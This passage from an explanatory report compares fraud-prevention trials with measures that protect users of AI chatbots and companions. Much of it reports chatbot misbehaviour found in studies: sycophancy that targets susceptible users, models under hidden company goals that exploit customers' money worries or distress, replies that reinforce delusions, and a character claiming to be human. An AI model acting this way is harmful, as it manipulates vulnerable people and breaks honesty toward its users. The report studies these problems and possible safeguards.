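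When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's wish during training, the model did learn to target users who wanted validation. It told almost all of them that they were not at fault, even when they were, and became stricter with other users than before. The study used one small model for most of the work and one kind of simulated user, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But the results suggest that whether a model targets susceptible users depends on how much it can tell about them during training.

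Many commercial chatbots store details about their users, and these can often reveal a good deal about them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a stored profile increased agreement with the user by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Information about a user's feelings can have a similar effect. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models that had this information often avoided giving an opinion, so the user missed criticism that might have helped.

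#### When a company sets the goal

A company's hidden instructions can also lead a chatbot to exploit what users reveal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a customer-service assistant. In one example, an airline passenger who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time until it received a hidden instruction to promote the voucher. It then recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

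Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option the company wanted, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. Among the nine open models, customers who said money was tight received exploitative replies more often than customers who said it was not. The hidden goal widened this gap by 10 percentage points, and it widened the gap between anxious and calm customers by 7 points.

A customer saying they had nobody to talk to made no such difference. When models did exploit this isolation, they often offered to be the one the customer could rely on, much as a romance fraudster does during grooming. The newest GPT model in the study hardly ever promoted the company's option, so this behaviour is avoidable.

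The study measured what the models wrote and did not track what customers did. But Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took advice from a chatbot with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the chatbot as helpful.

### The privacy cost of profiling

To find vulnerable users, a company would have to analyse conversations in which people reveal things they may have told no one else. The resulting profiles could help a counsellor, but a fraudster would find a list of people who are easy to mislead as useful as a list of past victims. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for adapting models to individuals, but accepts that a system that learns someone's emotional weaknesses could use them to manipulate that person.

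In the worked example, the company would wrongly label 99,800 people as vulnerable. Some might object if they found out, and others might stop confiding in the chatbot, which would hide the signs the company was looking for. If developers trained a model on user approval and gave it these labels, they would also recreate the conditions in which models learned to target susceptible users. Keeping the labels out of the training data and the model's inputs would reduce that danger.

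Japan changed its consumer-safety law in 2015 to provide for regional councils that can share information about people vulnerable to fraud. By 2022, 391 local governments had one, according to the study of Japanese fraud victims. A council may be able to send someone to visit a person on its list, but a chatbot company usually knows its users only through their accounts, so it has fewer ways to check whether a warning sign is real.

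Another option is to look for harmful replies instead of vulnerable people. Jiang and colleagues trained software to distinguish exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk. It was right 79% of the time when given only the chatbot's reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. This method still requires reading conversations, but it doesn't require keeping a file on the customer.

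The software missed more exploitative replies when customers had revealed a difficulty, perhaps because comforting and exploitative replies to such customers share many words. In a more realistic test, in which 9% of replies were exploitative, the software's average precision (roughly, the share of replies it flagged that were exploitative) was about 68%. It would be lower in a service where such replies were rarer.

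## Trials of measures against fraud

Questionnaires are poor at identifying future fraud victims, so most protective measures target either everyone or people who have already started to pay. Researchers have seldom tested whether these measures change real behaviour. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) also draws on studies of health campaigns, because its committee, which included officials, academics and companies, found so little research on fraud warnings.

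### Lessons and forewarnings

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 1,976 American adults into three groups. One group watched a three-minute video about the tactics of investment fraud, one read the same information, and one got no lesson. The tactics included promises of very high returns, pressure to act quickly and small gifts that make people feel obliged. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to accept three investment offers. The researchers adapted two of the offers from real deceptive pitches and copied the third from a large brokerage.

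They repeated the exercise six months later with some extra offers. Half of the people given a lesson also got a reminder after three months, in whichever format they had not yet seen.

| Average willingness to invest (1 to 10) | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson, first survey | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Text, first survey | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Video, first survey | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| No lesson, six months later | 5.8 | 4.8 |
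| One lesson, six months later | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Lesson and reminder, six months later | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, the lesson cut willingness to accept the fraudulent offers by more than two points but the genuine one by less than one, so people had mostly learned to recognise fraud, not just to distrust investments. Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had vanished. People who had also received the reminder were still about half a point more cautious than people with no lesson, roughly a quarter of the original effect, but even they preferred the fraudulent offers to the genuine ones.

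It is unclear why the reminder helped. It may have strengthened the first lesson, or people may have been more cautious just because they had been taught more recently. The trial had no group whose only lesson came at three months, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right from its results.

The least financially literate third of participants gained little or nothing from the reminder. Reading the text alone may have harmed the third who scored lowest on tests of numeracy, vocabulary and analogies. Six months later, they saw less risk of losing money in the fraudulent offers than similar people who had received no lesson.

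The trial also does not closely resemble long-con fraud, because participants judged offers from strangers. A lesson might have taught Carol to distrust high returns, but she would have had to weigh that lesson against her trust in Daniel.

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested forewarnings on people who had already fallen for telemarketing fraud (summarised in the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*). Older volunteers phoned these people and warned them about a type of fraud. Two or four weeks later, a researcher posing as a telemarketer phoned them, offered to help them get a government grant for a $279 fee, and asked them to accept a package containing an invoice.

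People who had been warned were less likely to accept without reservation than people who had not. A warning about the same fraud produced more flat refusals, but it worked only at two weeks. A warning about a different fraud still had an effect at four weeks, but it also increased the number of people who accepted the package sceptically, and they would still be invoiced for it.

The FTC committee suggests that people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details. That might explain why the less specific warning lasted, though it doesn't explain why people forgot the gist of the other one. Thinking about the gist of the fraud itself may not help much. In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, trying to change how people processed a fraudulent letter did not change their intention to respond, but the experiment had no control group.

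People may also fail to use a warning they once understood. According to the FTC review, *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* suggests that strong emotion makes people less able to recall and consider an earlier warning. This is a particular problem in romance fraud, where the request for money often comes with a crisis.

Frightening people in advance doesn't seem to protect them from fraud. In a study of telemarketing fraud cited in the review, researchers told people to imagine a man in a black ski mask at the door whenever they answered the phone. This did not stop them from engaging with a fraudulent offer later, but people who had worked out their own plan for ending such a call responded less.

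### Warnings at the moment of payment

A warning that appears just before someone pays doesn't depend on memory, but the person still has to think it applies to them. In a survey of 2,000 adults cited in the FTC review, 83% thought other people were more likely to be defrauded than they were. Wen and colleagues found a similar attitude among the 17 young Chinese victims they interviewed. Nine had seen a warning from the payment platform as they paid. Some took it for a general notice or a software fault. Four explained it away, and two asked the fraudster about it.

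Wen and colleagues then worked with Alipay, China's largest payment platform, to test warnings that seemed to be about the user's own transaction. Alipay already showed a general notice headed "Beware of Fraud" when its software detected a risky payment. For two months, randomly chosen users saw one of two new warnings instead. One described the current transaction as very likely to be deceptive, and the other began "You may be scammed".

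| Warning | Users who saw it | Share that ended in fraud | Safe payments that users continued, as a share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | About 4 million | 0.24% | 94.6% |
| "Highly likely to be deceptive" | 43,015 | 0.13% | 90.4% |
| "You may be scammed" | 153,470 | 0.17% | 90.9% |

The article prints the fraud rates without a percentage sign, but its significance tests make sense only if the rates are percentages. The rates imply that the new warnings reduced fraud by 46% and 29%, whereas the article reports reductions of 62% and 46%. Even the lower figures are large for a change of wording, and they come from real payments.

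For every fraud that the stronger warning prevented, it also led roughly 40 more people to give up or interrupt a safe payment. More than 90% of the people who read that their transaction was very likely to be deceptive were making a safe one. Alipay could not tell which users were in danger, so the warning worked by making a claim that was usually false. Users who see it often may learn to ignore it. The FTC committee found strong evidence that people get used to warnings and comply with them less, including new warnings that resemble ones they have seen. Two months may be too short to show this.

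The new warnings differed from the old one in several other ways, including their symbols and descriptions of what could go wrong, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from making the warning seem personal.

#### Staff, delays and a friend on the other side

Banks and shops can also have staff question customers. Staff can notice hesitation and ask follow-up questions, but fraudsters can prepare victims for this. The FTC review describes interviews with people who bought gift cards to pay fraudsters. The buyers had seen warning signs posted in the shops, but the fraudsters had coached them to ignore the signs. A fraudster could similarly tell Carol to say that the money was for a new kitchen. She might also lie without coaching, as Betty did when she hid her losses from her children.

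Another experiment in the review suggests that a printed warning does little when a friendly person is asking for the information. A researcher in a shopping area asked people to fill in a questionnaire that included their bank account number. Some copies had a warning at the top of every page never to share bank details. People who saw the warning were not significantly less likely to give the number than people who did not. The researcher had only a few minutes with each person, whereas Daniel had two months.

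Delaying a payment gives strong emotions time to fade. In one field test, people who had learned about fraudsters' tactics and the value of delaying a decision were later much less likely to engage with a fraudulent offer. The FTC committee notes that the advice to delay may not have been what helped. A delay should be most useful against frauds that depend on panic, such as a call claiming that a grandchild is in jail. Carol's trust had lasted two months, so it would probably outlast a day's wait, and Daniel could use the day to reassure her. A delay might help her more if someone else she trusted talked to her in the meantime.

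### Phone calls to victims who do not know

In January 2024 the FBI launched Operation Level Up to find people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud and warn them. Some are victims of romance-baiting, so the programme is closer to Carol's situation than lessons about investment offers are. Such frauds tend to run until the victim's money is gone, so an early call could prevent large losses.

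By the end of June 2025, agents had notified 6,475 people, 77% of whom had not known about the fraud, according to Justice Department figures reported by the law firm Orrick (2025). The department estimated the savings at nearly $401 million, or about $62,000 per person. KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* gives totals of more than 8,000 people notified and $500 million saved since the programme began.

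Some people were about to invest more when the FBI called them. Texas Border Business describes a man who was planning to invest another $1 million and a woman who planned to sell her home to invest $500,000. Neither invested any more after the call.

Telling people they are being defrauded can also put them in danger. In 2025, 38 of the 3,780 people notified (about 1%) were referred to a specialist for suicide intervention. A programme that tells people this needs someone who can stay in touch with them afterwards.

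The savings are less certain than the number of calls, because they depend on what people would have lost without a call. Some would soon have discovered the fraud or run out of money, and almost a quarter already knew about it. The woman who planned to sell her home might have failed to find a buyer. Others might have kept paying for a year, so the estimate could also be too low. Similarly, police in Western Australia have written to people whose transfers abroad suggested romance fraud, but some of those who then stop sending money might have stopped without a letter.

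A control group would solve this problem without denying anyone help. If agents have more names than they can phone in a month, they could draw lots to decide whom to phone first, then compare the payments of people they had phoned with those of people still waiting. This would also show whether some victims dismiss the call, as Vera dismissed the police.

### A randomised trial by post

Researchers tested letters to victims of mail fraud in a trial with a control group, described first in Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, and then in Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), *Calling all fraud fighters!*. The addresses came from payments that US postal inspectors had intercepted. These payments also supplied the sample for the survey on loneliness by DeLiema and colleagues. The inspectors hold such payments for about three months and then return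 them unopened, with a yellow "Return to Sender" sticker but no explanation.

The researchers randomly divided 2,857 addresses into three groups:

- The control group got only the returned payment.
- The letter group also got a letter in which the inspectors explained that the payment had gone to an address under investigation for fraud. It warned that other criminals probably now had the person's details, and gave examples of fraudulent offers.
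- The repeated-mailing group got the same letter with a brochure, followed by four more mailings about two weeks apart.

The extra mailings invited people to become "Fraud Fighters". They included a newspaper with victims' stories and a crossword, a leaflet about the criminals and what they do with the money, and a thank-you card. The brochure had a tear-off card that people could use to send in advice for others.

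Some of the post came back as undeliverable, and removing those addresses left 2,253. The inspectors kept intercepting payments to suspected fraudsters for the next four months. The researchers checked whether any came from the remaining addresses, so the outcome did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

| | Control | One letter | Repeated mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 766 | 763 | 724 |
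| Addresses that paid again | 219 | 200 | 170 |
| Share that paid again | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
| Share among victims also found in fraudsters' older records | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Share among other repeat victims | 29.2% | 30.6% | 28.0% |
| Share among those with one known payment | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Repeated mailings reduced the share that paid again by five percentage points, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. At that rate, the inspectors would have to send the full set to about 20 households to stop one from paying again within four months. The single letter made a difference of about two points, which could easily be chance, as could the difference between one letter and repeated mailings. The trial therefore shows that the full campaign was better than nothing, but not that the extra mailings were better than the letter alone.

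The undeliverable addresses could have distorted the comparison, because the researchers removed 228 from the repeated-mailing group and only 186 from the control group. But if they had kept them all and nobody at those addresses had paid again, the shares would have been about 18% and 23%, still five points apart.

Summaries of the trial make the benefit sound larger than the counts in the full report imply. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) gives a relative reduction of 22.4% for the repeated mailings, but the counts imply 18%.

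#### What the trial leaves open

The effect may not last. The researchers measured it over four months, and the extra mailings were still arriving for part of that time. The experiment by Burke and colleagues gives reason to expect the benefit to shrink once the mailings stopped. Some households may also have switched to responding to phone or internet fraud, which the inspectors could not see.

Only about a third of those who answered a later survey remembered the letter, so many recipients apparently took little notice of it. (The report's text gives 60%, but its table shows that this is roughly the share who did not remember it.) A forgotten letter can still work, since someone may throw away the next fraudulent offer without recalling why.

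Less encouragingly, 58 of the 154 households in the repeated-mailing group that answered the survey (38%) had paid again, compared with 64 of 190 (34%) in the control group. The report prints a lower percentage for the repeated-mailing group because it divides by the wrong total. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and people who answer surveys are unusual. They may be people who answer every letter they get, including fraudulent ones, which would make them especially hard to protect.

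More than a quarter of the control group paid again even after getting their money back. Stopping a payment saves that money, but a victim who isn't told why it was stopped may think it went astray and pay again. This is also a reason for banks to explain why they have blocked a transfer.

The trial is good evidence that a modest campaign can change what victims do. The effect may not be as large in romance fraud, because people who send $20 for a prize or a psychic reading may find it easier to stop than people who would lose a partner.

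### What makes a warning work

A warning works only if people believe whoever delivers it, and fraudsters impersonate the organisations most likely to deliver one. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that some have posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre and offered to recover victims' money. A genuine call from the FBI can therefore sound like another fraud. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* points out that people may also disregard a bank's advice when the fraudster claims to be from a bank. The postal inspectors had an advantage because the returned envelope was physical proof that they had intercepted the payment.

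Even a well-known institution may be less persuasive than a friend. In their experiment, Scheibe and colleagues had volunteers of about the victims' own age give the warnings, but did not compare them with younger callers or officials. The FTC committee lists the choice of messenger among the questions that still need research.

There is better evidence that a warning should refer to the person's own case. Alipay's users responded more to warnings about their current transaction than to a general notice, which fits the interviews in which victims assumed the notice was meant for other people. But the letter in the postal trial referred to a payment the recipient had made, and on its own it had no clear effect. People are probably more likely to notice a personal warning, but they won't necessarily act on it.

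The effect of shame is harder to assess because none of these trials compared a blaming message with a kind one. The postal campaign never called its recipients victims, since earlier research suggested that the word could threaten their self-image and make the message backfire. Embarrassment made up only about a tenth of the reactions people later reported, behind worry about future fraud, anger at the criminals and relief. About 85% of those asked wanted to hear from the inspectors again if they paid another fraudster. Langton and DeLiema, in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, advise social workers to be firm and direct but to explain how persuasive the fraudsters' tactics are. The advice is sensible, but it rests mainly on experience and on how people reacted to the materials.

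A warning also has to outweigh whatever the victim gets from the fraud. While preparing the postal campaign, Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims and two children of victims. One victim had not known that the offers were fraudulent and would have stopped at once on getting a letter. Another had suspected fraud but carried on because they were so attached to daydreaming about the winnings. A letter would have given this second victim little new information. Others had been lonely or bored, or had enjoyed the offers as a kind of gambling.

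The Fraud Fighter mailings may have met a little of this need by giving people regular post, a puzzle and a useful role. The role probably explains little of the effect, since only 5 of 38 people asked said they had returned the advice card. The survey offers weak evidence that company mattered. Among people living with a partner, 7 of 35 in the repeated-mailing group paid again, compared with 15 of 40 in the control group. Among those living alone, the figures were 36 of 78 and 34 of 89, so the mailings showed no benefit. These groups are small and the report compares many others, so the pattern could be due to chance. A better test would send the mailings to repeat victims who live alone, give some of them a weekly visitor as well, and compare the number of payments from each group.

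## Measures to protect users of AI companions

The postal inspectors could judge whether their letters worked by counting the payments people sent afterward. Companies that make AI companions have no such count of harm. They mostly test what the chatbot writes, which is easier to measure than how it affects users.

### Changing the model

OpenAI's best-known attempt to reduce sycophancy followed its own mistake. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that, by the company's account, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores each reply during training on several signals, including whether it is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this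 weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Their approval was poor evidence, since the company had trained the update partly to win users' approval.

OpenAI began restoring the previous version within three days. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over such problems. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres both began their spirals in May, after the update was withdrawn, so the older version was evidently sycophantic enough for such spirals to begin.

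OpenAI made a larger change in October 2025. Advised by more than 170 mental-health experts, it taught ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and guide people towards help (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the share of replies that complied with its rules rose between the August and October models from 51% to 98% for emotional dependence and from 27% to 93% for mental health. OpenAI created both tests for that release and used another language model to grade the replies. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

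Transluce, an outside research organisation, found a similar improvement in a test published in August 2026. It tested 77 model variants from eight developers in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The consumer apps no longer offered the older models, so Transluce tested them through the interface for software developers, and people who used the apps in 2025 may have received different replies.

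One of the newest chatbots could be many times more likely than another to confirm a user's developing delusion.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this late-2026 model responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did and applies its limits for under-18s more consistently. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a broader test than the company used before, built with more than 80 licensed experts and covering everyday problems as well as emergencies. Yet in October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

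Delusional spirals take place in long conversations, which OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists as a weak point of the company's safeguards. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. These summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so Brooks's belief that he could break the internet's encryption would not have triggered them.

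All these tests assess a companion's replies rather than their effects on users. The best evidence that better replies help users comes from the short experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which measured judgements and intentions after a single conversation. Research on fraud can't be used to predict the effects of retraining a companion, because fraudsters can't be retrained in the same way.

#### Whether users left for more flattering chatbots

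If users want flattery, a company that reduces it may lose them to one that doesn't. Some users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, but paying subscribers soon got it back, so for a while they had no need to switch. Other users have switched products to escape flattery. Nobody seems to have measured how many people switched for either reason.

ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than a billion by September 2026, which rules out a mass departure. But losing a million people to a more flattering companion would have barely changed the total, and they might have been the users most attached to being agreed with.

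Companies can sometimes add safety measures without losing users' approval. When OpenAI tested the safety summaries in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

In New York, the operator of an AI companion must notify every user that they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, but the opening notice is required only once a day.

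The obvious argument for this rule is that people who remember they are talking to a machine will become less attached to it. Two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, dispute this in an opinion paper of February 2026, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They point to several studies in which people became strongly attached to a companion they knew was a machine. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore make them more attached.

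Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could also hurt them. Someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them may feel lonelier after yet another reminder. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who had expressed that wish.

Their first point is well supported, and it undermines the case for reminders as a cure for attachment. The predictions of harm are more speculative, because the paper reports no experiment comparing users who saw reminders with users who didn't. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them. Companies could easily run such a study by randomly varying when reminders appear.

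In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it, but its flattery swayed them about as much. Brooks's case suggests why. He talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, so a notice every three hours could have reached him up to 100 times. The notices would have reminded him that he was talking to an AI, which he already knew, without mentioning his theory.

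Judging by the fraud trials, the effect would probably also be weak. People get used to repeated warnings, and Alipay's customers responded less to a general notice than to one about their own payment. A similarly specific notice for Brooks might have said that he had asked many times whether the theory was real and that ChatGPT could not check it. A company would have to monitor conversations to write such notices, and they would interrupt many people who were in no trouble.

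Reminders may be more useful where a chatbot claims to be a person. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking Character.AI's characters in November 2026 whether they were human. One posing as Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Few people would take that literally, but a character with an ordinary name and job might fool someone, and a reminder would then correct a factual mistake.

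### Breaks and limits on use

A reminder every three hours to take a break reaches very few people. The average participant in the MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and even someone who confides in a chatbot for two hours every night would never see the reminder. It does reach people like Torres, who at times talked for up to 16 hours a day and most needed sleep.

A break may help less if the user then returns to the same conversation, because the agreement already in it makes more agreement likely. A break, like a delay before a payment, would probably do more good if the user used the time to talk to somebody else.

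Stricter limits have better evidence. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely. But the heaviest users gained no more than the lightest, which weakens the case for a limit aimed at heavy users. A limit also cuts off useful conversations, not only harmful ones. A night-time limit might have helped Ms. A after 36 hours without sleep, but it would also stop a frightened person from talking to the companion at four in the morning.

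### Lessons for users

Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Ask ChatGPT*, give the usual advice to check important answers elsewhere, keep up with friends, and treat the chatbot as a tool rather than a substitute for people. They also hold users fully responsible for what they do with the chatbot's output. The advice is sound, but they offer no trial evidence that it changes what users do.

Knowing about sycophancy protected simulated users, but it did little to help the programming students whom Bo and colleagues studied notice sycophancy. The effect of a school lesson on the subject would probably fade without repetition, as the effect of the lesson on investment fraud did within six months.

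Teaching users a habit would be more promising, much as planning how to end a call helped people resist telemarketing fraud. A chatbot user could resolve to talk to a person before giving up a medicine, a job or a friend on a chatbot's advice. Such a rule can work even if the user doesn't notice any flattery.

### Alerts to a parent or trusted contact

Secrecy helped keep many fraud victims trapped, so it seems sensible to let a chatbot company tell someone else when a user may be in trouble. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if ChatGPT detects signs that a teenager may be in serious distress.

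Deciding when to send the alert is difficult. In the earlier example of a million users, a fairly accurate test was wrong about more than 98% of the people it flagged. A false alert does more damage than an unnecessary notice on a screen, because it reveals that the user has been confiding in a chatbot and perhaps what they said. The parent may also be the problem, as with the user who had asked a chatbot to be a "pretend parent".

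Fraud victims seemed more willing to accept advice from people they had chosen to confide in. An adult who names a contact while well might likewise be more willing to listen to that person later. A contact who receives an alert about the user would need to know what to do, because FBI agents found that even a well-meant warning can put someone at risk of suicide.

### What the law requires

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

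California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. That seems broad enough to include a general assistant, although the law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. New York passed a second law in October 2026, which applies to minors from January. The table compares the main duties under California's law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), New York's existing law (including New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) and New York's new law (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026).

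| | California, in force | New York, in force | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Notice to all users, at the start and every three hours | Chatbot may not suggest to minors that it is human, alive or has feelings |
| Break prompt | Every three hours for known minors | None | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | Company must have a protocol and refer users to help | Company must have a protocol and refer users to help | No content that encourages or facilitates either, for minors |
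| Flattery | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Banned for minors |

The laws already in force deal mainly with suicide and with users who are mistaken about what the chatbot is. They would not have required ChatGPT to say anything to Brooks about his theory.

New York's new law goes much further. Besides banning flattery, it forbids chatbots to claim a personal relationship with a minor or to encourage secrecy, which is one of romance fraudsters' main tools. Chatbots also may not use personal information that a minor gave more than twelve hours earlier. This restriction could reduce sycophancy as well as attachment, since stored profiles made several models more agreeable in tests. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

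The law does not define flattery, and Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks where ordinary encouragement ends and prohibited flattery begins. Another clause bans anything framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. A cautious company might therefore stop its chatbot from making any judgements, but a teenager who has quarrelled with a friend may need to hear that the friend has a point.

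#### Whether the laws work

Nobody appears to have evaluated the effects of either law in force. California's law requires companies to report annually to the state from July 2027, but the reports will cover only how many times the companies referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting it. The reports won't show whether anyone who saw a referral contacted the service.

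The nine state laws due in 2027 offer a better opportunity, because researchers could compare users in those states with users elsewhere, before and after the laws take effect. The comparison will fail if companies make the same changes nationwide.

Another California law, signed in September 2026, requires companies to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to an independent audit, according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). An audit can show whether a company did what it promised, but showing that children are better off would still require studying the children.

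### Talking someone out of a false belief

Most of these measures aim to prevent false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot could undo a false belief. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

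In follow-up experiments by the same researchers, the effect disappeared when they told the model not to use facts or evidence. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated belief, in which people protect a cherished idea whatever they hear. It fits Kunda's milder theory, in which people give up a conclusion when they can no longer make a reasonable case for it.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a chatbot told to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as a chatbot told to argue against it lowered belief. People preferred the chatbot that argued for the theory. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief.

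Conspiracy theories are easier to correct in this way than many beliefs about chatbots. Journalists and engineers have answered the popular ones in detail, so the model has plenty of evidence to use. Nobody has published a rebuttal of a theory Tom invented last week, and no fact would clearly refute a woman's belief that her companion understands her. Participants also agreed to the conversation and had not lost a job or a marriage over the theory. Nobody has tested the method on people in a delusional spiral, and arguing with someone who has psychosis could make matters worse.

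Accounts from former users suggest what can end a spiral. Brooks gave up his theory after taking his doubts to another chatbot, while Torres took his back to ChatGPT and stayed in the spiral. Doubts may therefore help most when users raise them somewhere other than the original chatbot, but two cases can't show what usually works.

The Human Line Project brings harmed users together. Such a group could help even people who already know the truth, because they may feel as foolish as fraud victims when they have just stopped believing in a great discovery. Other members have made the same mistake and are less likely to blame them. But people who recover without help may never contact a group, and those who still believe have no reason to. So a trial would have to compare people offered a place with others on a waiting list, and follow both to see who goes back to the chatbot.

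### Which measures have been tested on outcomes

Corrective conversation and giving up AI are the only two of these measures with evidence of an effect lasting weeks, and neither study was about people in a delusional spiral. For the other measures, researchers have measured only the chatbot's replies or people's immediate reactions, if they have measured anything.

| Measure | What researchers have measured | Result |
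|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic model | Replies to simulated users; real people's judgements and intentions after one conversation | Fewer delusions reinforced; people less sure they were in the right |
| Notice that an AI is writing | Judgements after one reply | Lower trust, but flattery worked about as well |
| Break prompts | No trial | Unknown |
| Two weeks without AI | Loneliness and contact with people | Small improvement |
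| Lessons | Intentions, in trials about fraud | Faded within six months |
| Alerts to a parent or contact | No trial | Unknown |
| Corrective conversation | Belief in conspiracy theories | About 20% lower after two months |
| Companion laws | No evaluation | Unknown |

### Protection, autonomy and real comfort

Suppose a widow talks to an AI companion every evening because she enjoys it, knowing that it is software and that it flatters her. She is harming nobody, and it is hard to see what right a company or a state has to stop her. Some users who defended GPT-4o said it had saved their lives. They saw a safer model as a loss imposed by people who had never needed GPT-4o.

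John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* suggests when this objection holds. Mill thought it right to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows the danger, he should generally decide for himself. Users who don't notice a chatbot's subtle sycophancy are like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Most of the students misled by an agreeable chatbot did not notice, so making it more honest by default would not deprive them of anything they had knowingly asked for.

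The widow's case is different because a ban on warmth would override her informed choice. But warmth and honesty can't be entirely separated. Kirk and colleagues found that people who used a warm version of an AI for a month came to see AI as more conscious, a change none of them had agreed to.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose as a compromise that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. The user could ask the chatbot to carry out instructions, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would. The chatbot would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. The researchers recognise that heavy-handed guidance can drive people away. They also admit that regret or progress towards a goal may take months to appear, which makes them much harder to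 train on than a thumbs-up.

People who choose an optional mode that challenges them are probably those who need it least. Making the mode the default would reach more people and still let them turn it off. But a user who wants to keep believing he has made a great discovery could turn it off as soon as it began to contradict him, much as one user in Moore's logs kept pasting in words to get around the safeguards. A company could let users decide in advance that turning the mode off will take a day. Some gamblers already restrict themselves in advance by asking casinos to turn them away.

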